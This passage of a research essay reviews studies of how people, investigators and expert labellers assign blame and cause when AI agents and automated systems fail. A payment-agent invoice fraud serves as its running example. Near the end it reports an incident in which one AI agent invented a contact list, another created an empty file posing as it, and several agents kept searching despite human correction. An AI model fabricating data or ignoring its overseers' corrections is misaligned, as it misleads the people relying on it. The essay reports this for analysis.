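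People seem to hold a machine less responsible when a person can be held responsible too. A machine that drove towards the pedestrian was rated 57.2 if a person failed to correct it and 68 if a second machine failed to. In the second study, a fully automated car that made the mistake alone was rated 75.6, compared with 59.5 for a machine that drove while a human monitored it and 48.5 for a machine that monitored a human driver.

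This effect was smaller under more realistic conditions. When the stories looked like newspaper articles, the human scored about 11 points higher than the machine. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was 2.6 points, which was still statistically significant but too small to help much in predicting what any one reader of a crash report will think.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022), participants accepted that a driver whose mind had wandered was less aware of the situation and less able to intervene, but they still mainly blamed the driver. Other researchers call a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because the nearest human operator is held more responsible than their control over the event justifies. The employee in the invoice case could be in the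 same position if the company kept a "review payments" button that no one had time to use.

Studies of partly automated cars have produced differing results. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis in 2021, publicised an experiment in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver.

### One driver and one mistake

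When there is only one driver, people usually judge a machine more harshly than a human. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, had 198 people read six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. For half the groups the driver was a person, and for the other half a machine. A second study used five stories and 317 people. In both studies, participants rated the machine higher than the human on blame and causality, though the second study's result for simple situations was inconclusive.

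The difficulty of the situation affected causality ratings more than the type of driver did. On a 100-point scale, the average rating in the second study was about 77 for mistakes in simple situations, 63 in novel ones and 50 in complex ones. Reviewers may therefore see an agent as less of a cause if the incident report explains how hard its task was.

Franklin and colleagues could not explain why machines scored higher. Participants expected mistakes from machines slightly more than from people, which under the counterfactual account should have made a machine's mistake look like a weaker cause. One possible explanation is that people hold machines to a higher standard and do not want them on the road until they drive better than humans do. In that case, the machine breaks a prescriptive norm even when its mistake is unsurprising. The same conflict could arise when a reviewer chooses whether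 to judge a payment agent against its own record or that of human clerks.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, studied crashes in which another driver was at fault. People still judged the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver in the same position, and were more inclined to consider how the self-driving car could have avoided the crash. This fits the counterfactual account well, since people notice an unfamiliar kind of driver and can more easily imagine it behaving differently. Reviewers might similarly suspect a new payment agent in an incident where it did nothing wrong.

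Legal training may not remove the tendency. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) presented hypothetical accidents to more than 900 trial judges. The judges assigned more liability when a self-driving car was involved than when a person had driven in an otherwise identical accident.

In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), a robot, a person or a corporation made the same decision in a story about agriculture. Summarising the result, Carro and Lagnado write that the robot received less blame than the person or the corporation, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes the blame for the three as relatively similar. Unlike the machine drivers, the robot did not receive more blame than the person in either summary.

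### Responsibility that must add up to 100%

How researchers ask about responsibility can also create a trade-off between the parties. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used five stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 7.8% to the AI, 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company and 16.9% to the government. Participants who thought the AI had more of a mind assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company.

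Joo's second study was about an AI that decided who got vaccines first. To make the AI seem more human, Joo described it to some participants as a tall 30-year-old called Tay who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. The 163 participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. Tay scored 3.03, compared with 2.36 for an AI without a name or hobbies. The company's rating did not fall when the AI was Tay; it was 6.04, compared with 5.63 otherwise, and the difference was not significant.

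In the third study, Joo went back to percentages and told 101 people about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as "a fun-loving guy" called Tony who played the guitar, participants gave it 10.2% of the responsibility instead of 5.8%, and the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. These results are fragile. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.04 and 0.045. The more usual two-tailed tests would double both, putting them above the conventional 0.05 limit.

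The company therefore benefited only when giving points to one party meant taking them from another. A form with a single box for "root cause" forces a more extreme version of this trade-off, because a reviewer who names the agent cannot also name the company. If the form also calls the agent by a human name and describes what it "wanted", it might shift responsibility away from the company in a way that separate questions about each party would not.

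### Why the findings conflict

Several of these disagreements disappear once it is clear whom each study compared the machine with. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine in one crash with a person in another, while Awad and colleagues compared a machine with the person sharing its car. People can blame a machine more than they would have blamed a human driver in its place, but less than the person sharing the car, so there is no single answer to whether people blame AI more than humans.

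The person's apparent control also affects blame. Readers can easily imagine the driver of a partly automated car using the steering wheel. Beckers and colleagues cite several experiments in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when the person inside could not override the vehicle. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* reports a similar pattern among 396 participants, who put little blame on the users of fully autonomous vehicles and a lot on manufacturers and the government.

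Lack of control does not clear users completely, however. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants and found that people still held the occupants of driverless cars responsible. Participants expected the occupants to foresee what might follow from using such a car, though they did not think the occupants had more control over the driving. Similarly, if a company removed every human approval from its payment system, people might ask why it chose such a system, even if they no longer blamed the employee on duty.

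The studies also differ in what the AI did. The AI in the bank story worked out a criminal plan, while the photo software in Joo's study applied a wrong label. That may be one reason why the bank AI scored 80 out of 100 for causality and the AIs in Joo's study averaged under 8% of the responsibility, though percentages divided among four parties would be lower in any case. Ratings also depend on whether the outcome is good. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), a human driver with an active AI assistant scored 68 points more for responsibility than the assistant when the car crashed, but participants held the two about equally responsible when there was no crash.

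Finally, studies differ in what they mean by "the machine" and "responsible". Awad and colleagues combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it, whereas Carro and Lagnado found that people judge an AI and its developer quite differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also describes earlier research in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. A reviewer who names the payment agent as the cause may therefore not have decided whether its vendor should refund the $40,000.

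### An experiment on the agent's breach alone

The experiments in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) come closest to isolating the effect of a broken norm. The three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine acted independently and either kept to a norm or broke it. Participants put more blame on whichever party broke the norm, and in the first two studies this effect was no different for machines than for people. In the third, more blame for one party meant less for the other, whether the other was a person or a machine.

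This result conflicts with Carro and Lagnado's conclusion that a new human in the story affects only the judgements of other humans. It also differs from Awad and colleagues' finding that a machine gets less blame than a human when both make mistakes. The difference may be because the two drivers shared a car and one was supposed to supervise the other, while the parties in Meier and colleagues' studies acted separately. But in the shared cars the human driver scored higher even when the machine was the supervisor, so supervision cannot be the whole explanation.

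No experiment from 2026 seems to change only whether an AI agent broke a norm while keeping its conduct, its autonomy and everyone else's behaviour the same. The invoice case would suit such an experiment. In both versions, the payment agent would receive the false invoice, pay it without checking the supplier and produce the same log. Company policy would require a check in one version and make it optional in the other, and would allow the employee's permission in both. Participants would rate the agent and the employee separately and then name one cause, as on a real form.

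If people see the agent as an actor or a malfunctioning part, its rating should be higher when the policy requires a check, but this should not happen if they see it as they saw the gardener's fertiliser. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with and without the policy in the agent's instructions, to see whether people care what the agent had been told.

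## Tests of professional investigators

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people, who may have judged causes as they did because they lacked practice. Professional investigators have training and experience, and their job is to get the cause right. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* that real investigators also have to decide what information to look for before they can interpret it. Woodcock and colleagues therefore developed simulated investigations, in which participants gather evidence as well as judge it.

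Researchers have since run similar exercises with people who investigate workplace accidents and given written scenarios to experts in patient safety. None of this research involved AI agents, so it applies to reviewers of AI incidents only by analogy.

### A worker or a tyre with a bad record

Reviewers often know something about the people and equipment involved before they start. In the invoice case, a reviewer might remember that the employee had ignored security rules before, or that the payment agent had made mistakes the previous month. MacLean (2010), in *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, surveyed 169 Canadian investigators about such knowledge. Of the 153 who answered the question, 70% usually knew the people involved and 76% knew the equipment. Most thought it best for an investigator to have this knowledge. In their comments, they mostly described it as a help in collecting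 and interpreting evidence, but more often as a hindrance than a help in reaching a decision.

MacLean then tested its effect on 153 students and, in a separate experiment, on 39 professional investigators. Participants investigated an accident in which a truck tyre exploded while a worker was filling it with air, injuring a bystander. Before investigating, they read a safety report about the worker and another about the tyre. One report described a poor safety record, and the other was neutral. As a supposed warm-up, participants also explained how the worker or tyre with the poor record could have caused a different accident.

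Some participants then saw a slide show about *tunnel vision*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's first idea and to ignore the rest. It gave examples from industrial investigations and encouraged participants to consider other explanations. The others saw optical illusions.

After reading about the explosion, participants divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tyre and other factors. They then received two more pieces of evidence, one pointing mainly to the worker and one mainly to the tyre, and divided the cause again. The table gives the professionals' average answers.

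| Slide show | Poor record | Worker's share at first | Tyre's share at first | Worker's share later | Tyre's share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions (12 people) | Worker | 68.8% | 15.8% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
| Optical illusions (11 people) | Tyre | 26.4% | 50.9% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| Tunnel vision (6 people) | Worker | 31.8% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 34.2% |
| Tunnel vision (10 people) | Tyre | 40.6% | 28.6% | 52.6% | 23.0% |

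Professionals without the training initially gave the worker a share 42 points larger when the worker had the poor record than when the tyre did. The extra evidence reduced this gap to 16 points, which could easily be due to chance in such small groups.

An investigator has some reason to consider a worker's safety record, because a worker who is often careless is more likely to have been careless this time. MacLean's view that the safety records are irrelevant to the explosion is therefore debatable. The experiment can't show how much weight the records deserved, because no group read two neutral reports. The warm-up may also have strengthened the effect, since participants had just practised blaming the worker or the tyre.

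The instructions also limited the professionals' answers. In a pilot test, some had assigned part of the cause to management, supervision or training, so MacLean told participants in the main experiment to consider only direct causes, such as a person's actions or faulty equipment. On a real form with a box for "root cause", the same people might have named poor supervision. The results therefore show that a record can shift professionals' judgement between a worker and a tyre, but not that professionals would consider only those two causes.

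Participants were also poor judges of how the report affected them. The untrained professionals who had read about an unsafe worker rated the report's influence at 3.4 on a nine-point scale, where 3 meant "slightly influenced". On average, professionals who thought the report had influenced them said it had helped a little. Asking reviewers whether an employee's reputation affected their findings is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

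### What the training changed

The training seemed to work well at first. Trained professionals who had read about an unsafe worker gave the worker and the tyre almost equal shares. MacLean concludes that the training reduced bias.

The later answers make this less certain. After the extra evidence, trained professionals assigned 34.8% of the cause to the worker if the worker had the poor record and 52.6% if the tyre did. This 18-point gap is about as large as the one among untrained professionals, but in the opposite direction. Trained professionals may have corrected too much for the record they had read. One of the groups had only six people, so this could also be chance, but trained students who had read about a bad tyre also ended up assigning significantly more of the cause to the worker.

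MacLean suggests that training helps people correct for a bias they have noticed, but not for the *fundamental attribution error*, a more general tendency to explain events by people's characters rather than their circumstances. If this is right, warning a reviewer not to assume that the new payment agent is at fault could lead them to blame the employee instead.

The training also led professionals to want more information before deciding and to attribute a larger share of the cause to factors other than the worker and the tyre. It did not lead them to suggest significantly more possible causes, although the slide show had encouraged them to think of alternatives.

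Experience seems to have helped as well. Professionals suggested an average of 2.9 possible causes, compared with 1.9 for students, and assigned 23% of the cause to other factors, compared with 9%. These comparisons are rough because the two groups took part in separate experiments with slightly different instructions.

### A checklist that pointed to the worker

MacLean also suggested that structured charts, which some companies already used, might help investigators consider more alternatives. In a later experiment, one common type of chart led participants to consider fewer.

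In *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019), professionals and students investigated a simulated industrial accident. Each received a file indicating that the worker had an unsafe history, that the equipment did, or that neither did. They then searched a database of evidence and recorded their conclusions on either an open-ended form or a "Cause Analysis Chart", a checklist of substandard actions and conditions that may have contributed to an accident.

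Participants who used the checklist identified the causes less accurately than those who used the open form, and judged the worker to be more of a cause. Professionals who used the checklist also looked at fewer pieces of evidence. Neither form removed the effect of the history in the file. This experiment is better evidence of error than MacLean's earlier one because it measured accuracy and included a file without an unsafe history.

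The experiment does not show which feature of the checklist caused the problem. Investigators may have stopped looking once they found a box that fitted. The list may also have directed their attention to broken norms, since calling an action "substandard" means that it falls short of some standard. In the invoice case, a reviewer with such a list could easily tick a box for the payment agent's skipped check, but would find it harder to choose one for the mail agent, which forwarded what looked like an ordinary bill, or for the absence of a one-day hold on payments to new suppliers.

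A form for AI incidents that offers only "user error", "model error" and "malicious input" might narrow an investigation in the same way. But the experiment tested only one checklist, and a list of questions to investigate might work better than a list of faults to tick.

### Separating facts from opinions

A more limited remedy is to make investigators separate what a witness observed from what the witness thinks. MacLean and Schael tested this on professional investigators and students in *Investigating Workplace Investigators* (*Applied Cognitive Psychology*, July/August 2026). Participants received biasing background information and then a witness statement containing both possible facts and opinions. They separated the two either before or after judging the witness's credibility, the statement's value as evidence and the likely causes of the event.

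Participants who sorted the statement first mistook fewer opinions for possible facts, but they judged credibility and cause no differently from the others. Professionals made fewer sorting mistakes than students. Professionals who sorted first considered the statement less useful for working out what had happened. Investigators can therefore get better at evaluating a piece of evidence without changing their minds about the cause.

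The logs of AI agents also mix factual claims with assessments. If the payment agent writes that it sent $40,000 to a supplier, a reviewer can check this against the bank's records. If it writes that the invoice looked legitimate, that is an assessment, and it may not describe what led the agent to pay. Marking which statements are assessments is worthwhile, but MacLean and Schael's results give little reason to expect that it will correct a biased choice of cause.

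They see more promise in controlling what background information investigators receive. For example, a company could withhold the employee's disciplinary record until the reviewer has written a first account of the incident. But some background is useful, such as a record that the payment agent has skipped the same check before.

### The same conduct with a worse outcome

A reviewer usually knows how an incident ended before learning how it began. *Outcome bias* means judging the same conduct more harshly because it ended badly. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) surveyed 212 people recruited through the social network X to study this bias. The participants were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare workers and 41 experts in patient safety or investigations. Thirty of the experts had a clinical background.

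Each participant read three scenarios based on real hospital incidents (a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose), along with the findings of an investigation into each. Lea and colleagues kept the events and findings the same but varied the patient's outcome: little or no harm, severe harm, or death. Each participant saw each outcome once.

Participants rated how responsible the staff were for causing the incident on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.99 for little or no harm, 3.16 for severe harm and 3.25 for death. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed close to 4 whatever the outcome, so participants held staff more responsible for a death without considering it easier to prevent. The responsibility question combines cause and accountability, so we can't tell which judgement changed.

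Participants could then choose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive. The table shows how many people in each group chose at least one punitive recommendation.

| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 of 100 (25.0%) | 27 of 100 (27.0%) | 34 of 100 (34.0%) |
| Healthcare staff | 9 of 71 (12.7%) | 9 of 71 (12.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) |
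| Experts | 6 of 41 (14.6%) | 5 of 41 (12.2%) | 10 of 41 (24.4%) |

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias but does not remove it. Experts held staff less responsible on average, with ratings of 2.82 for clinical experts and 2.66 for other experts, compared with 3.39 for healthcare staff and 3.67 for the public. But lower averages do not show that the outcome influenced experts less. The proportion choosing a punitive recommendation rose between the mildest and worst outcomes by about 10 percentage points among experts and 9 among the public. The experts' increase came from only four people, so it is uncertain whether expertise reduces the bias at all.

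The overall effect on responsibility was also small, about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Lea and colleagues argue that small effects could add up because many people make decisions during an investigation. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their participants received completed findings, whereas an investigator who knows from the start that a patient died might also search for different evidence.

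The outcome had a larger effect on how important participants thought an investigation was. Their average rating rose from 4.09 for little or no harm to 4.73 for death. Companies that also prioritize investigations by outcome will learn more about harmful AI incidents than about near misses with the same causes.

The agents and the employee would have behaved the same way even if the bank had recovered the $40,000 within an hour. A company could check for outcome bias by giving a second reviewer an execution trace that stops just after the payment, with no information about the loss. That reviewer would probably still guess that something had gone wrong, but not how badly. Lea and colleagues recommend research on hiding outcomes from investigators.

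### Root causes in Hong Kong's hospitals

In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) examined 214 completed investigations of serious incidents at Hong Kong's public hospitals between October 2016 and September 2018. The reports listed 504 root causes, an average of 2.4 each. Kwok and colleagues classified 249 of these (49%) as system factors, 233 (46%) as staff behaviour and 22 (4%) as patient factors. Some reports listed only staff behaviour.

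The 46% figure depends on one classification decision. It includes 152 cases in which, according to the reports, staff had not followed a policy or guideline. Kwok and colleagues used a British framework that classes such cases as task factors, but they moved these cases to staff behaviour because safety researchers regard a "violation" as a type of human failure. If they had counted the cases as system factors, along with the other task factors, staff behaviour would have made up 16% of the root causes and system factors 80%.

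Kwok and colleagues themselves doubted that many of these cases were violations, which in safety research means deliberate departures from a rule. Many reports used the term when someone had forgotten a checking step or had been unaware of the situation. These reports contained no evidence of intent and no investigation of why the person had departed from the policy. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a report that records a "policy violation" when nobody has checked whether the policy was in the agent's instructions.

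These figures cannot show that the investigators were biased. Staff behaviour may have contributed to all 233 cases in which investigators named it. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents were medication errors that could have caused death or permanent harm, and people prescribe, prepare and give most medicines. To measure bias, researchers would need an independent account of what contributed to each incident, including factors missing from the reports.

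There is better evidence that the investigations were often shallow. Kwok and colleagues rated 626 of the 760 recommendations (82%) as weak, meaning they relied on changing people's behaviour or only called for further study. Training and education alone accounted for 466. When a report named staff behaviour as a root cause, it usually recommended retraining the person involved or telling colleagues about the incident.

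Kwok and colleagues blame a lack of training, among other things. The hospital authority had last run its own course on root cause analysis in 2009, and many of the clinical experts on its panels knew little about safety science. But the researchers did not compare trained panels with untrained ones, so this explanation is untested. The panels do show that people can be experts in the work under investigation without being experts in investigating. Similarly, an engineer who knows language models well may have no training in finding the causes of an accident.

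The way a report describes an accident can also influence the corrective actions its readers suggest. *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports about the same real accident. The original focused on human error, the second analysed the strengths and weaknesses of the working system, and the third presented each person's account in full. Each reader then suggested corrective actions.

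About 28% of the suggestions from readers of the original report focused on the people involved, compared with 8% for the second report and 5% for the third. Only readers of the original report suggested punishment. However, the two new reports also included background facts that the original left out, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the facts. In practice, the wording and the choice of facts go together, because a writer who thinks the employee caused the loss has little reason to describe the default settings the employee accepted.

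### The norm effect in professional work

A safety record, a checklist, a bad outcome and a broken rule can all make a person look like more of a cause, but each affects an investigation differently.

| Influence | What researchers changed | Tested on professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior information | The safety record of the worker or equipment | Yes, workplace investigators |
| Checklist | The form for recording causes | Yes, workplace investigators |
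| Outcome | The harm to the patient | Yes, healthcare staff and patient safety experts |
| Norm effect | Whether someone broke a rule during the event | Apparently not on professional investigators |

Prior information can change what investigators believe happened. MacLean's participants did not know whether the worker had made a mistake or the tyre was faulty, so they had to infer which. In most studies of the norm effect, participants already know what happened and only judge the causes. A reviewer could therefore avoid being swayed by prior information about what happened and still be influenced by norms when judging the causes, or the reverse.

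In the model of Icard and colleagues, if people judge a careless act against the worker's own record, the act is less abnormal, and so a weaker cause, when the worker is habitually careless. But MacLean's untrained professionals saw the worker with the poor record as more of a cause. They may have used the record to guess whether the worker had been careless this time, rather than to judge how unusual carelessness was for that worker.

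Outcome bias differs from the norm effect because judgments change with the outcome even though the conduct and the rules stay the same. The formulas of Icard and colleagues and of Quillien and Lucas contain no term for how bad the outcome was, so neither predicts the results of Lea and colleagues. A wish to blame someone for a death would explain those results more easily.

The most common root cause in the Hong Kong reports was a failure to follow a policy or guideline. This pattern is consistent with a norm effect, but it would also appear if such failures really were the most common contributing cause. A simulated investigation could separate the two explanations by giving professionals the same evidence with and without a rule against what the worker did. Experts who label failures in agent logs and official boards that investigate major accidents cannot provide this comparison, because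 each real case has only one set of rules.

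## Expert labelling of failures in multi-agent systems

Researchers who build software to find faults in multi-agent systems need examples with known answers, so they ask experts to read the execution trace of a failed run and mark the agent and the step that caused the failure. These experts know the technology and may spend half an hour on a single trace, so they are more like reviewers of AI incidents than the participants in most other studies are.

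The failures are simpler than most incidents because they come from test tasks, such as finding a fact on the web or fixing a bug. A failure usually means a wrong answer or faulty code, and nobody loses money. The labels also cover only what happened in the trace. In the invoice case, a labeller could mark the mail agent's forwarding or the payment agent's payment, but not the employee's permission, the fraudster or the vendor's default settings.

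### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out the task in a form that several later studies adopted. Their dataset, Who&When, contains labels for 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if:

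Z(the run as it happened) = 1 and Z(the run with step t corrected) = 0

The steps before step t stay the same, and those after it change "to ensure correctness". If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause.

This is the but-for test with two additions. The factor must be a mistake by an agent, and a tie-breaking rule reduces the candidates to one. To call a step a mistake, a labeller needs a standard for what the agent should have done. If the mail agent made a mistake by forwarding the false invoice, that is the decisive error because it came before the payment. If forwarding it was reasonable, the decisive error is the unchecked payment. Two labellers could agree on every fact in the trace and still disagree about which error was decisive.

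Read literally, the definition makes the first mistake in a run the cause every time, because the steps before it were right and correcting it makes the later ones right too. The annotators' written instructions could lead to a different answer. Annotators first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake and then chose one of that agent's steps. Under the instructions, they were to "allow for some subjectivity" and to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. An annotator who thought the unchecked payment was worse than the forwarding would therefore name the payment agent, although the forwarding came first.

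Three experts on AI agents labelled the failures, spending between 23 and 31 hours each. They divided the runs among themselves, so at first only one person labelled each run. Each expert was unsure about between 15% and 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until they all agreed, and then each expert checked a colleague's work.

The 15% to 30% figure measures the experts' own doubt rather than disagreement between them. An expert can feel certain about a label that a colleague reading the same trace would not have chosen. The later check may not reveal this, because accepting a reasonable label is easier than arriving at it independently.

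### Three experts who did not confer

Disagreement is easier to see in MP-Bench, a dataset of 289 traces that In, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Of these, 169 traces, averaging 33 steps, came from a hand-designed system. The other 120, averaging 8 steps, came from teams of agents that software had assembled.

Three experts with five to more than ten years of relevant experience independently labelled every trace. They had passed an interview and a trial task, and each spent about 115 hours on the work. They could mark as many steps as they liked, and for each one they explained what was wrong and what the agent should ideally have done.

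| Who marked the step | Share of all steps marked by anyone | Share of all marks |
|---|---|---|
| All three experts | 16.2% | 30% |
| Two experts | 27.8% | 35% |
| One expert | 56.1% | 35% |

The last column can be calculated from the one before it by counting each step once for every expert who marked it. It implies that if one expert marked a step, the chance that a given colleague also marked it was only about 48%. The table leaves out steps that nobody marked, so the experts agreed about more of each trace than it suggests.

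According to In and colleagues, experts disagree about where a run failed because each compares it with a different idea of the correct course. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code, so the two analysts place the failure at different steps.

Each expert's "ideal action" describes what the agent should have done, and so how the run could have gone differently. It combines a norm with a counterfactual, so the web-or-code example fits Halpern and Hitchcock's view that disagreement about norms can become disagreement about the cause. Unlike most evidence about norms, this example involves technical experts reading real traces.

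However, the example does not show how many disagreements arose this way. Some faults may have been marked by only one expert because the other two missed them. The instructions asked experts to mark every repetition of a fault, so an expert who overlooked the fifth repetition of a bad search would appear to disagree with colleagues who noticed it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing experts one another's marks and asking whether they had missed the step or thought it was correct.

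The experts also had to decide whether each action was correct, which is a question about error more than cause, since many mistakes do no lasting damage. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three computer science students look for mistakes in 50 failed runs from earlier datasets. All three students marked the same 381 mistakes, or 7.6 per run. Excluding the one mistake in each run already labelled as the cause, the agents later repaired 62% of these mistakes, and another 7% had no effect on later steps.

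The students had strict rules and had to cite evidence for every mistake, but they still agreed only moderately about which steps were mistakes. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People evidently find it hard to agree on what went wrong in a long trace, even before they consider what caused the failure.

MP-Bench ranks the marked steps by how many experts chose them, so that developers can fix the unanimous ones first. That is a sensible place to start, but the most obvious mistake may not be the most important one to fix. If the payment agent's log contained "supplier check skipped", all three experts would probably mark it, but the company might gain more from narrowing the permission.

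### Discussion until everyone agrees

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aimed for a single agreed label for each failure. Its dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems and records each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. The inputs can change the label, because an agent that ignored a policy may write exactly the same thing as one that never received it. According to Chen and colleagues, developers cannot reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, or about 39 runs, because its logs contain only outputs. Who&When still labels each of these failures with an agent and a step.

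Three annotators experienced in building and debugging multi-agent systems labelled the runs and noted any doubts. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed on every label. Before the discussions, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, since Chen and colleagues also write that the annotators divided the runs among themselves.

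Discussion can correct an oversight, for example when one annotator points to a line the others missed. It can also lead an annotator with a different but reasonable standard to accept the others' choice, and the final label does not show which of these happened.

TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake does not count as decisive if a later agent is supposed to catch it. If one agent makes up a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, the annotators mark the verifier's step.

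In the invoice case, this definition selects the payment agent if company policy requires it to check the supplier, because that check could still have prevented the loss after the mail agent forwarded the bill. If the check is optional, the label could move back to the mail agent, even though neither agent's actions have changed. Because a change in a norm can change the label by definition, researchers could not use such labels as neutral answers when testing whether norms influence reviewers.

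### What an agreed label hides

Qi and colleagues had three annotators label the cause of each of 110 failed coding runs. They omitted the 24 runs in which no two annotators chose the same step. For the remaining 86, average pairwise agreement was 66.7%, which implies that all three annotators agreed on 43 runs and one dissented on the other 43. Including the 24 omitted runs lowers average pairwise agreement to about 52% and unanimous agreement to 39%. The published dataset lists one cause for each of the 86 failures, including those with a dissent.

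Agreement was much higher, at 91%, for 400 customer-service runs in which agents had to follow the written policies of an airline or a shop. In one run, a customer wanted to upgrade only the outbound flight. The agent offered to do this, although the policy required the same cabin class for every flight in a booking. Written rules may help annotators agree by specifying what an agent should have done.

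Other explanations are possible. The customer-service runs averaged 29 steps, compared with 120 for the coding runs. In both groups, annotators also saw labels suggested by three language models and details of the requirements or tests that the run had failed. The final customer-service labels matched individual models' suggestions between 53% and 77% of the time, so the annotators did not simply copy any one model, but the suggestions may still have made their labels more similar.

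Labellers can also agree because they follow the same convention. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed customer-service runs by single agents. Only 66 of them (11%) contained a step after which success was no longer possible. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while it could still have completed the task. By convention, the label for such a run is the point where the agent gave up.

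As a result, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the trace, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. In these runs, as in Mill's example of the absent sentinel, the agent failed through something it did not do. Annotators who all followed the convention would agree perfectly because of the convention, not because they had evidence that the last step was special.

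Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *ReplayRCA* that when annotators give a failed run a single label, a different but equally valid place to repair the run counts as an error. They therefore judge a diagnosis by rerunning the agent with one step changed.

### Disagreement and shared bias

Reviewers who share a bias can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose three reviewers read a hundred traces like the one in the invoice case and always name the payment agent, because it is the only party that broke a written policy. They would agree on every trace, but all three might be giving too little weight to the employee's permission.

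Unbiased reviewers may also disagree if four factors were all necessary and the form has room for only one. They might have agreed if the form had let them name several factors together, as Konuk and colleagues' participants often preferred to do. The level of agreement is therefore not enough to prove that reviewers are biased or that they are accurate.

The labelling studies measure disagreement between experts. None of them gave experts the same trace with and without a rule against what an agent did, so they cannot show whether experts are more likely to name an agent as the cause because it broke a rule (abnormal inflation). Even if experts usually marked agents that broke their instructions, that would not be enough to show this effect, because the researchers asked them to look for mistakes.

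The experts knew that the runs had failed, and in several studies they also had the correct answer, which could have affected all their labels in the same direction. A search that looks careless to someone who knows the answer may have looked sensible when the agent ran it. Comparing three experts' labels cannot reveal this effect if all three knew the outcome.

An experiment could measure both disagreement and bias with traces like those in MP-Bench. All the experts would see the same actions, but half would read that the agents had instructions to search the web first, and the other half would read that the agents could start with a web search or another method. Each expert would mark which steps were wrong and, separately, which steps caused the failure. A clear instruction might make the experts agree more but also bias them all towards blaming the step that broke it. If so, a company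 that judged its reviewers only by how often they agreed would mistake a stronger bias for better work.

### Failures without a decisive step

Some failures have no single mistake whose correction would have prevented them. In these cases, *DCFA* (2026), which presents a method for finding decisive errors automatically, chooses the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. That works if correcting one error would help more than correcting any other. But if two payment agents both approve a false invoice and either approval is enough to release the money, correcting only one does not reduce the loss, and the definition gives no reason to choose between them.

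*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a harder case called *diffuse causation*, in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and no step is decisive. The report distinguishes this from cases where the record is incomplete and from cases where it is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify.

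In their view, better record-keeping can solve the last two problems, but the labelling studies suggest that this is too optimistic about the second of these. TraceElephant's annotators could see everything each agent received and wrote, yet their first choices of step still differed. Even when detailed records show what an agent knew, reviewers still have to decide which standard to apply to its conduct.

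A long chain of errors does not always mean that causation is diffuse. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Many steps contributed to the wasted time, but at least two were plainly mistakes.

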